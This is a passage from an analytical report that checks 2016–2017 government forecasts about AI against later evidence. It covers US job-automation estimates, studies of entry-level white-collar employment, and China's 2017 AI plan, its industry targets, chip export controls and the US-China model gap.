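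None of these numbers is a forecast of job losses. Arntz and colleagues pointed out that firms are slow to adopt new technology, that workers can switch to other tasks, and that technology also creates demand for labour. The White House noted that, in ordinary turnover, about 6 percent of American jobs disappear every three months as businesses shrink or close, and slightly more appear elsewhere. At that rate, the economy loses and replaces as many jobs in about two years as Frey and Osborne thought were at high risk.

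### Creativity, judgement and dexterity

The wage pattern followed from an assumption about what AI could do. The White House stated that AI could detect patterns and make predictions, but "cannot replicate social or general intelligence, creativity, or human judgment". Well-paid jobs tend to need these abilities, so they seemed safe. This description of AI was accurate in 2016, but the forecast also depended on it staying roughly true for another ten or twenty years.

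Frey and Osborne wrote that producing something new was not particularly difficult for a computer. They thought the main obstacle to automating creative work was stating what people value in it clearly enough for a programmer to encode. They thought social intelligence was hard to automate for a similar reason, because people rely on a great deal of common sense that they can't easily put into words.

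Both arguments assume that somebody has to write the knowledge down as explicit instructions. Language models learned much of it from ordinary text and from people's ratings of their answers, so nobody had to define a good joke or a tactful reply. Frey and Osborne nearly anticipated this for one occupation when they suggested that programs might eventually learn from large databases of code how to write software to a person's specification. Yet they gave application developers only a 4.2 percent chance of automation, presumably because that job rates highly for originality.

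There was also early evidence against the social part of the assumption. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), John Ayers and colleagues compared doctors' replies to 195 medical questions on a public internet forum with ChatGPT's replies to the same questions. Health professionals who didn't know which replies were ChatGPT's preferred them in 79 percent of evaluations and rated them as more empathetic. The doctors were volunteers who often wrote very short replies, and a written answer is only a small part of caring for a patient. Still, the result was well beyond what the White House had thought possible for AI.

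The assumption about creativity has failed, since AI now writes fiction, composes music and proves long-standing mathematical conjectures. The assumption about social intelligence has failed for written conversation but largely holds for work that requires a person to be physically present. The assumption about judgement is harder to assess, because AI can often give sound advice on a decision, but managers, judges and doctors also take responsibility for their decisions.

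The White House also expected jobs that need manual dexterity to remain in demand, because robots were clumsy. That expectation has held. Frey and Osborne shared it, but it barely affected their scores. Their high-risk occupations had an average manual dexterity rating of 36, compared with 22 for their low-risk ones. They gave dishwashers a 77 percent chance of automation. Their program had learned to rate jobs with little creativity or negotiation as easy to automate, even if the work required dexterity.

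### The estimate for drivers

The White House made its most specific estimate about driving. Its Council of Economic Advisers calculated that driverless vehicles might threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million existing jobs. The council listed the occupations that consist mainly of driving and estimated a range for the share of jobs at stake in each. The share was lower where drivers had other duties. School-bus drivers, for example, also look after children, which someone would still have to do on a driverless bus.

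For heavy trucks, the government had counted 1,678,280 drivers in May 2015, and the economists used weights of 0.80 to 1.0:

- lower estimate: 1,678,280 × 0.80 = 1,342,624
- upper estimate: 1,678,280 × 1.0 = 1,678,280

They did the same for the other occupations and added up the results.

| Occupation | Jobs | Weights | Jobs threatened or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 0.80–1.0 | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
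| Light-truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 0.20–0.60 | 165,300–495,910 |
| School and special bus drivers | 505,560 | 0.30–0.40 | 151,670–202,220 |
| Self-employed ride-hailing drivers | 364,000 | 0.90–1.0 | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 0.60–1.0 | 108,580–180,960 |
| City and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 0.60–1.0 | 101,170–168,620 |
| Total | 3,723,930 | | 2,196,940–3,089,990 |

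Heavy-truck drivers make up more than half of either total, so the estimate depends mostly on the weight given to them. The economists drew on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of planned technology, but didn't show how they got from these to a lower weight of 0.80. A lower weight of 0.40 would have reduced the lower total to about 1.5 million.

In May 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.04 million heavy-truck drivers, over a fifth more than in 2015. The company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request.

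Driverless taxis have come further. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than half a million rides a week on American city streets. If a human driver manages two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, this is the work of about 6,000 full-time drivers, or roughly 1 percent of the taxi and ride-hailing jobs in the White House's table. Waymo stopped using freeways that month, after California barred its driverless cars from them because several had entered a construction closure. Heavy trucks do much of their driving on freeways.

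The White House warned that the changes could take "years or decades", because people adopt a technology some time after it becomes possible. That was good advice in 2016, when several car companies were promising driverless cars by about 2020. The warning also leaves the estimate without a deadline, so it cannot yet be called wrong about the loss of driving jobs. The evidence so far suggests that this loss will be slow.

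White House economists concluded that automation would probably reach drivers before housecleaners, and so far it has, as no robot can yet clean an ordinary house as well as a person. Both jobs need relatively little education, and a machine doing either would have to navigate complicated surroundings. But a driverless car has a definite destination and a set of traffic rules, while "clean the house" could mean almost anything. The economists' conclusion improved on their source, Frey and Osborne, whose program had given light-truck drivers and housekeeping cleaners the same score of 69 percent, even though experts had labelled the drivers automatable and the cleaners not.

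Cashiers, whom the White House had named alongside drivers, fell in number in the United States from about 3.5 million in 2015 to about 3.3 million in 2023. Self-service checkouts and online shopping probably explain most of the decline, and neither depends much on AI.

### What French and British advisers assumed about work

In France and Britain, advisers made fewer numerical claims. *Anticipating the Economic and Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Janin and Hindi, 2017) reported on work for France Stratégie, a policy institute attached to the prime minister's office. In a foreword, the institute's head, Michel Yahiel, wrote that machines were taking over some repetitive tasks. He wanted training that would help workers benefit from machines instead of competing with them. He thought nothing could be worse than seeing the changes as inevitable, because they depended largely on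 collective choices.

Villani held a similar view a year later. He wanted people and machines to complement each other, and hoped that schools and employers would develop creative and social skills, which he expected to be hard to automate. He also proposed a public laboratory to study how work was changing. The Lords committee was more cautious. It expected AI to enhance many jobs, eliminate many others and create some that were still unknown, and it called forecasts of the balance between these effects speculative. It asked the government to invest heavily in retraining.

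The Lords committee's statement has held up best, mainly because it didn't say which jobs belonged to which group. Villani took more of a risk by treating creativity as protection against automation, which was the same mistake the White House made. His laboratory would have been useful whichever workers AI affected, because it required officials to keep looking at the evidence.

### Which jobs language models can speed up

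Shortly after GPT-4 came out, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues tested the wage pattern directly for the United States in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality.

Human raters and GPT-4 separately sorted the tasks and activities listed in O*NET into three groups: no exposure, exposure to a chatbot on its own, and exposure only with extra software that someone could build around the model. The main measure counts each task in the last group as half. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, three exposed to a chatbot on its own and four only with extra software, its score is (3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10, or 50 percent. On this measure, about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations that scored at least 10 percent, and 19 percent were in occupations that scored at least 50 percent.

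Eloundou and colleagues then grouped occupations by how much preparation they require. The scores below are those of the human raters.

| Preparation | Example | Median income | Average exposure | Workers in occupations with exposure above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Dishwashers | $30,230 | 6% | 0% |
| 3 to 12 months | Customer service representatives | $38,215 | 16% | 6% |
| 1 to 2 years | Electricians | $54,815 | 26% | 11% |
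| 2 to 4 years | Graphic designers | $77,345 | 47% | 35% |
| 4 years or more | Lawyers | $81,980 | 43% | 26% |

A full-time job at $20 an hour pays about $41,600 a year, so the first two rows roughly match the low-paid group in the White House report. In 2016 that group had by far the highest scores, and by 2023 it had the lowest. The two sets of scores measure different things, since Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do a whole job and Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a model could speed up its tasks. But the direction clearly differs, even more so in some individual occupations.

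| Occupation | Chance of automation (Frey and Osborne) | Exposure to language models (Eloundou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | 23% | 84% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | 83% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 82% |
| Public relations specialists | 18% | 81% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0% |
| Motorcycle mechanics | 79% | 0% |
| Bricklayers' and tilers' helpers | 83% | 0% |

These are extreme cases, and the two methods give similar ratings for much clerical work. Both, for example, rate preparing tax returns as very easy for a computer. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations with more routine mental work tended to be more exposed, while those with more routine manual work tended to be less so. The assumption that AI would first take on routine tasks was therefore right about routine office work, but it wrongly included routine physical work and left out much writing,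 analysis and programming. The assumption that low-paid work would be the most open to automation has proved wrong for language models, which are by far the most widely used AI systems at work, though robots could later make it more accurate.

The exposure scores also have weaknesses. Most of the raters knew language models well but not the occupations they were judging. Their ratings matched GPT-4's only about two-thirds of the time when the three exposure groups were counted separately. The rating instructions described a model that could read only 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. Current systems have neither limit, so the scores are probably too low, especially for scientific work, which Eloundou and colleagues rated as less exposed than writing or programming.

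A job's exposure also isn't enough to predict whether it will disappear. Suppose a translator can now finish a page in half the time and charges half as much. The work will support fewer translators if orders less than double, but more if orders more than double because customers can now afford to translate manuals and websites as well as contracts. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not separate tasks in which AI helps a worker from those in which it replaces one.

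The reversal affects the advice that governments gave. In 2016 the White House wanted all Americans to have access to affordable education after high school, and expected strong demand for software developers. Frey and Osborne wrote that low-skilled workers would have to acquire creative and social skills. A degree may still be a good investment, but it no longer protects people from automation, as the White House had implied it would. The scores suggest that an electrician who became a graphic designer would be moving into work more exposed to AI.

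### Employment since ChatGPT

By 2026 there was also direct evidence on jobs, though AI was only one of the things that had changed since 2022. Companies had hired heavily after the pandemic, interest rates had risen steeply and many people were still working from home.

A report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US found that American white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. The gap came from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. The report suggested AI as a possible cause.

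This is the opposite of what the White House expected. But white-collar employment started falling in April 2023, only a month after GPT-4 came out and before many companies had found a use for it, so at least the first part of the fall must have had other causes. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, which nobody can check.

Less educated workers have not suffered the losses that the White House feared. The Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page lists a Wall Street Journal headline from September 2026 calling the job market for Americans without college degrees one of the best in years. Low wages had already risen faster than high wages after the pandemic, mostly because employers were competing for scarce workers. Because AI had little to do with this wage growth, it is better evidence against the forecast of growing pressure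 on low-paid workers than for any theory of how AI affects wages.

The most detailed evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used monthly records from the large payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees. It divided occupations into five groups by their exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

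Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Some of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of the exposed jobs disappeared.

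Several details point towards AI. The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025 and kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people used the AI model Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or growing where they used it more as an aid. The gap also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology companies and computer occupations. In an earlier note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they argued that interest rates affected overall employment but did not explain well why entry-level hiring had fallen so much more.

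A possible explanation is that new graduates mostly know what textbooks and manuals can teach, and language models learned from the same kinds of text. Experienced workers know things that nobody wrote down, such as which client needs careful handling. If this is right, Frey and Osborne were correct that unwritten knowledge protects people, but that protection depends more on experience than on occupation.

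Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and employment of young workers in more and less exposed jobs had at times diverged before ChatGPT. In a summary of the findings, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they added that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Earlier versions of the study estimated gaps of 13 and 16 percent after adjusting for changes at individual firms. Results from that method have since become more sensitive to the researchers' choices, and the researchers now emphasise the simpler comparison.

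The same data show very little effect on employment when workers of all ages are counted. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Other researchers have also found small effects or none. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the first 33 months after ChatGPT came out. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread.

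*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of AI use among 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, but the effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out average changes of more than about 1 percent. However, these results describe chatbots up to 2024, and by late 2026 AI systems could do much longer pieces of work on their own. A study of people who already have jobs can also easily miss people whom employers never hired.

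Call centres fit the forecast of 2016 better than most workplaces. The work is fairly routine and not well paid, and language models can do much of it. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the data company Revelio Labs reported that employment was 5.3 percent below its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for lower pay. But in the Philippines, one of the world's main locations for call centres, the industry association told The Straits Times that its contact centre and business process firms had added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

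## China's targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

In a plan released in July 2017, China's State Council aimed for the country to be level with the leaders in AI by 2020, ahead in some technologies by 2025, and the world's main centre for AI innovation by 2030. It also set a target size for the AI industry at each date. American, British and French advisers rarely said how good their countries should be at AI by a particular year.

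| By | Position China should reach | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Growth needed per year in the core industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | 114% |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies and applications leading the world | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | 22% |
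| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | 20% |

The targets come from DigiChina's translation. The last column is calculated from them, starting with the research firm iiMedia's estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017, which appeared in Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017). To meet the targets, the core industry had to more than double every year until 2020 and then grow by about a fifth a year.

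### A race that planners could schedule

The State Council set these as targets for ministries, provinces and companies to meet, not as forecasts. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, compared the document to a list of wishes for Santa. They found no single clear aim like the Moon landing, and little about how to reach the goals apart from spending money. But they warned readers not to dismiss it, because officials had put political capital into it and would back it with considerable resources.

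Still, the dates make sense only on two assumptions about AI. The first is that progress is steady enough for officials to plan it five years at a time. The second is that a country that is behind can catch up by training people, spending money and learning from the leaders before they move out of reach.

Chinese officials had reason to believe both, because Huawei and ZTE had recently made great progress in 5G mobile networks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, this encouraged China's leaders to rely on industrial policy again. These leaders mostly thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. In these fields, a follower knows what to build, and next year's product is usually a better version of this year's. A new kind of AI would upset the schedule, because a country could catch up in the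 old kind just as the leading countries moved on to the new one.

Japan's roadmap of March 2017 also had three phases, but it set no targets for world ranking or industry size. Until about 2020, companies would use AI and data within separate fields. The public would then use them across fields until some time between 2025 and 2030, after which the fields would link up into what the government called an ecosystem. The five-year range was a sensible way to admit uncertainty. The roadmap's assumption was partly right. Public use arrived in the second phase, with ChatGPT, but it did not depend on companies first building up AI and data field by field, because one model trained mostly on web text was useful in many fields.

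### The research directions

The State Council chose five main directions for research:

- big-data intelligence, which turns large amounts of data into knowledge and decisions
- cross-media intelligence, which combines text, images, sound and video
- swarm intelligence, in which many people or machines work on a problem together, usually over the internet
- hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines think together, in some cases through a direct link to the brain
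- autonomous systems, such as driverless vehicles, drones and robots

The plan also called for longer-term research that might change the whole approach to AI, in advanced machine learning, quantum computing and brain-inspired intelligence. Brain-inspired intelligence means networks and chips that copy more of the brain's workings than ordinary neural networks do.

In hindsight, this programme contains most of the ingredients of a language model. The State Council wanted computing models with "natural language understanding at the core". It listed unsupervised learning, which needs no labelled data, and small-sample learning, which resembles the few-shot learning of GPT-3. It also asked for supercomputing centres for AI and for systems that could understand and generate language in many styles and on many subjects. The term "cross-media intelligence" fairly describes current models that handle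 pictures and speech as well as text.

But the lists of research directions were so long that almost any later success would have matched something in them. They covered eight areas of theory and eight of technology, each with several topics. Language processing was the last technology listed, and its methods included grammatical logic, symbols for words and concepts, and deep semantic analysis. The State Council also wanted enormous knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. The lists did not include the idea that one very large network, trained to predict text, could perform many of the tasks covered by the other research directions.

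By 2020 the programme had moved closer to the language models that came later. The government's call for research proposals that year, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, included a project on language understanding that was to gather knowledge from huge amounts of internet text and supply a "general language model", although it was still to build on databases of linked facts. Another project was to produce customer-service systems that could pass a Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a person, in at least three fields. The first project in the call addressed a real problem, that neural networks needed too many labelled examples. Researchers were to study the responses of the cerebral cortex and build a network of at least a million artificial neurons with a memory like the brain's.

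The State Council correctly expected progress to come from learning with fewer labels and from language. The biggest advance of the period did not need the plan's brain-inspired networks or fact databases, though the plan gave brain-inspired work until 2030 to produce major breakthroughs.

### The industry ministry's numbers

In December 2017 the industry ministry set performance targets for 2020, which DigiChina also translated. Besides the one for translation software, they included the following.

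| Product | Target for 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, average over several settings | 96% accuracy | Over 97% on leading platforms by December 2019, in unspecified conditions |
| Speech recognition from five metres away | Over 92% | No agreed test |
| Working out what a user wants | Over 90% | No agreed test |
| Face recognition in complex moving scenes | Over 97% of faces detected, over 90% recognised | No agreed test, but Chinese companies were among the world's best |
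| Diagnosis from medical images | Over 95% of common diseases detected, under 1% false negatives, under 5% false positives | No agreed test |
| Chip for training neural networks | 128 trillion calculations a second, and over 1 trillion per watt | Speed target met, efficiency target narrowly missed |

The speech figure comes from China Electronics News (2019), a trade newspaper, which named Baidu, iFlytek and Sogou among the platforms. The target was probably met only in fairly easy conditions. In the 2020 call for proposals, officials were still asking researchers for 95 percent accuracy on casual speech in customer-service calls, which suggests that companies could not yet do better than that on such speech.

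The medical target combines a 95 percent detection rate with a false negative rate below 1 percent. A program that detects 95 percent of cases misses 5 percent, so the two figures conflict unless the ministry counted them in different ways. The other accuracy targets are almost as hard to check, since a face-recognition program may do very well on passport photographs and badly on a dark street.

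The chip target is clearer. In May 2017, seven months before the plan, the American company Nvidia had announced a chip that could do about 120 trillion calculations a second of the kind used in training. The ministry was in effect giving Chinese companies three years to match it. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019, a year early and with twice the required speed. It could do 256 trillion calculations a second at 310 watts, or about 0.83 trillion per watt. But in May 2020 Nvidia announced a chip capable of 312 trillion, so Huawei was still behind the leader despite having passed the fixed speed target.

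The ministry had separate targets for chips inside devices such as phones and cars. It wanted these chips to support at least one mainstream type of neural network, and it gave three examples. The transformer, which Google researchers had published six months earlier, was not among them.

The ministry's assumption that engineers could reach these levels by 2020 held wherever it can be checked, except for the chip's efficiency. But these targets called for improvements to existing products, the easiest kind of progress to schedule.

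### In step by 2020

In 2020 China was in step with the leaders in some kinds of AI but not others. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese companies dominated the world market for face recognition and were clearly ahead in computer vision for surveillance. Tsinghua University's *人工智能发展报告 2020*, a review of ten years of research, ranked China second to the United States in more than ten branches of AI, including language processing and chips, and first in the number of papers on multimedia and connected devices. China still had to catch up in robotics, computer graphics and the theory of computing.

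When OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, no Chinese organisation had anything comparable. In April 2021 Huawei announced a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters. In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, announced a larger one, though only part of its network was active at a time. Neither model had much effect outside research. Matching GPT-3's size was fairly easy once OpenAI had shown that such large models worked, but in 2022 OpenAI turned its model into a product, and Chinese companies had to start catching up again.

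China therefore met its 2020 target in the applications its planners were watching but missed it in generative AI, which soon mattered most. Chinese leaders seem not to have noticed the gap for some time. The Carnegie Endowment writes that many in the Communist Party believed China had caught up with or even overtaken the United States in important areas of AI, which made them more willing to impose strict rules on technology companies. ChatGPT came as a shock, and the government softened its draft rules for generative AI in 2023 partly because it now believed China was behind.

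China's targets assumed steady progress, and that assumption failed. In May 2020, seven months before its first deadline, China had nearly caught up in the kind of AI that existed in 2017, but the field had started to move to a different kind.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the 2025 targets

The assumption that a follower could catch up held up better. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's o1. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the school mathematics competition that DeepSeek used in its training reports, compared with 79.2 percent for o1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored slightly lower than o1, at 71.5 percent to 75.7 percent.

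DeepSeek also published its method and made the model open-weight, meaning anyone could download, run and modify the trained network. OpenAI had done neither with o1. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that investors were startled and American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value. Gul attributes China's strength to its dozens of capable developers, compared with three leading ones in the United States.

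Other Chinese companies followed. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests models, examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI (2025) found it the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though behind the leading American ones, and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) cites a comparison in which Chinese open-weight models made up 17.1 percent of AI model downloads worldwide by 2026 and American ones 15.9 percent. Downloads measure popularity rather than ability, and these models are popular partly because they are free.

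The State Council wanted some Chinese technologies to lead the world by 2025, and open-weight models are a good example of one that did. It also wanted breakthroughs in AI "with autonomous learning ability", a phrase that fits how DeepSeek trained an early version of R1, with rewards and no worked solutions.

On balance, China met the part of its 2025 target that concerned applications but probably missed the part that called for major breakthroughs in basic theory. DeepSeek found clever ways to save computation and gave the first full public account of how to train a reasoning model, but OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible. The transformer, the scaling laws and instruction training also came from American companies or from DeepMind in London. Lin writes that Xi Jinping has acknowledged significant gaps in original innovation.

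### Measuring the industry

On paper, the money targets were the easiest to meet. The industry ministry put the core AI industry at 51 billion yuan for 2019 (Xinhua, *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019*, 2020) and at 77 billion for the first half of 2020 (China Daily, 2020). If the second half matched the first, the 2020 total was 154 billion, just over the target. But the industry would then have tripled from its 2019 size in the first year of the pandemic.

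A research institute under the same ministry put the industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1 percent from the year before (Xinhua, 2021). This implies about 263 billion for 2019, five times the ministry's number. The institute may have been counting more than the core industry, but by its measure the industry had passed the 2020 target a year early and was growing far more slowly than the ministry's figures showed.

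China's core AI industry also reached its later targets early. The minister said in June 2022 that it had passed 400 billion yuan, the target for 2025 (Global Times, *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan*, 2022). Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) gives the official figure for 2025 as more than 1.2 trillion yuan, so the industry passed its 2030 target five years early.

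The figures for the size of China's AI industry in 2024 don't fit together well. China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) cites a ministry institute's figure of 40 percent growth in 2025, which implies a total of about 860 billion yuan for 2024. But Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) gives the capital's core industry in 2024 as nearly 350 billion yuan and calls this half of the national total, which would be about 700 billion.

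The main difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the AI industry. Zhu, Geng and He, in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, note that AI still has no generally accepted definition. The definition they propose for statistics on the core industry includes chip design, chip manufacturing, basic software and data services, a category that extends to e-books, online music, films and games. For other companies, they would search business descriptions for 110 keywords, including "database", "blockchain" and "computer programming", and ask government departments to confirm the matches. When they tried the method on one region, they found that revenue grew by 11.6 percent in 2024 while profits fell by 2.1 percent.

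Revenue is a poor measure of AI progress. In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, according to Lin. A price war like this lowers revenue per user even as models improve. By its own figures, China has met all three core-industry targets, but this is weak evidence that the State Council's assumptions about technology were right.

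### The weakness in chips

The State Council's admission that China lagged in high-end chips was one of the best judgements in any of the strategies, and the United States later exploited the weakness. Huawei had designed the Ascend 910, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured it, and American rules cut off that supply in September 2020. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips from any company, along with the equipment for making them.

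These controls can't explain why China was surprised by ChatGPT, which came out less than eight weeks later. The Carnegie Endowment considers their early effect modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s, compliant Nvidia chips that exchanged data with one another more slowly than the unrestricted version. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. The United States extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023.

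Followers also need less computation than leaders. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, a company with half the leader's computing power would be eight months behind, and one with a tenth would be 27 months behind. Chinese developers have mostly been less than 27 months behind, so either they had more than a tenth of the leader's computing power for a single training run or they saved computation in other ways.

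Some of those ways are in dispute. Lin writes that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax trained their models on answers from American ones, a technique called distillation, and that Chinese companies have smuggled restricted chips through South-East Asia and the Middle East. The White House has called the distillation a "deliberate, industrial-scale campaign". If distillation accounts for much of China's progress in catching up, Chinese developers would find it harder to overtake the models they learn from than to follow them closely.

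The chip shortage seems to have become more serious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Lin reports that DeepSeek later looked for state-backed investors who could offer computing power, and that it adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips. The shortage is also partly China's own choice, because the government has stopped companies from buying some American chips they could legally import, so that they will buy from Huawei. This policy may slow Chinese developers for several years but help them later if Huawei's chips improve quickly enough.

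The State Council had assumed that China could keep learning from others while it built its own chip industry. Software ideas kept crossing borders in papers and open models, but chips did not, because one government could restrict their supply. A missed target in 2030 might therefore be better evidence of the effect of export controls than of whether a follower can catch up in AI.

### How much the plan had to do with it

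Commentators disagree about whether the 2017 plan produced this progress. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2025) describes China's rise as steady and credits years of disciplined policy and close cooperation between government and companies. Lawfare lists the plan's main methods: more public money for research, competition between local governments to attract companies and experts, and partnerships that steered private firms. The plan also used an existing system of government venture capital. The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese governments set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018. The plan directed this system towards AI, including in inland areas that private investors ignored.

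As early as August 2017, Creemers and colleagues doubted that government scientists and planners would lead China's AI development, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. Triolo and Scott (2019), in *China’s AI trajectory is set by entrepreneurs and international collaboration*, argued that outsiders were wrong to attribute the boom to the plan. Lin, a former CIA analyst, now gives market forces as much credit as the state. He describes a brutal contest between thousands of firms, in which provincial governments back rival champions, often against Beijing's wishes.

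China's share of global investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, but this is weaker evidence of the plan's effect than it looks. The State Council released the plan when more than half of 2017 was over, so investors must have been enthusiastic already.

The government picked national champions to build platforms for particular applications: Baidu for driverless cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech, as MacroPolo's *The Plan* records. The list did not include general language models. Alibaba's best-known contribution to AI became its Qwen language models, which were unrelated to its assignment. DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project and at first avoided outside capital and state money. Officials became much more attentive after it released R1. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had a prominent seat at Xi's meeting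 with business leaders in February 2025, and by June 2026 a state AI fund was negotiating to lead a $7.35 billion investment in the company.

Government still contributed. The publicly backed Beijing Academy was building large language models well before ChatGPT, and many of its researchers later joined companies. The Diplomat (2025) describes how provincial reforms in the 2010s made it easier to start a business in Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city. The game developer behind *Black Myth: Wukong* moved part of its operations there in 2018, and its founder named local support as a main reason. Policies like these help whichever technology turns out to matter, so officials don't have to predict it.

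Public policy probably helped DeepSeek most through education. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of about 200 DeepSeek researchers had studied and worked only in China. The plan called for new degrees in AI, but the first 35 universities got permission to offer them only in 2019, and their first students graduated in 2023. Most of DeepSeek's staff would therefore have taken older courses in computing and mathematics, which China had been expanding for decades.

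The plan seems to have mattered most for the narrow applications it described, where the state was often the customer, as with surveillance cameras. For language models, private companies, a large supply of well-trained graduates, and openly published research mattered more than the plan.

### The gap in late 2026 and the 2030 target

By 2026 few observers doubted that China was second only to the United States in AI. The German broadcaster DW reported that China's lag in the best AI had shrunk from up to five years to a few months. More exact estimates give the gap either in months or as a percentage.

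| Estimate | Gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, best open-weight models from any country since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Stanford University's AI Index, 2026 | 2.7% |
| China Daily, October 2026 | About 3% |

Epoch AI adds that every frontier model since 2023 was American. Its separate estimate for open-weight models is a useful check because the best of those models are Chinese. CAISI is part of a rival government, but its result (2026) is close to Epoch AI's. The percentages come from Caixin Global (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which called the gap the smallest on record.

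The same gap between two models can be reported as 3 percent or as eight months, though the percentage sounds much smaller. Many chatbot rankings use a rating system like the one in chess. If one model has 1,500 points and another has 1,460, the difference is 2.7 percent, and users would prefer the higher-rated model about 56 percent of the time. Months are easier to interpret because a percentage also depends on where the scale begins. But when progress speeds up, a gap of eight months represents a larger difference in capability than it used to.

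The gap may be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, citing export controls, domestic chips that are still maturing, and American efforts to stop distillation. A nine-month gap would be within the range of recent years, but staying a few months behind year after year would still fall short of the State Council's 2030 goal of leading.

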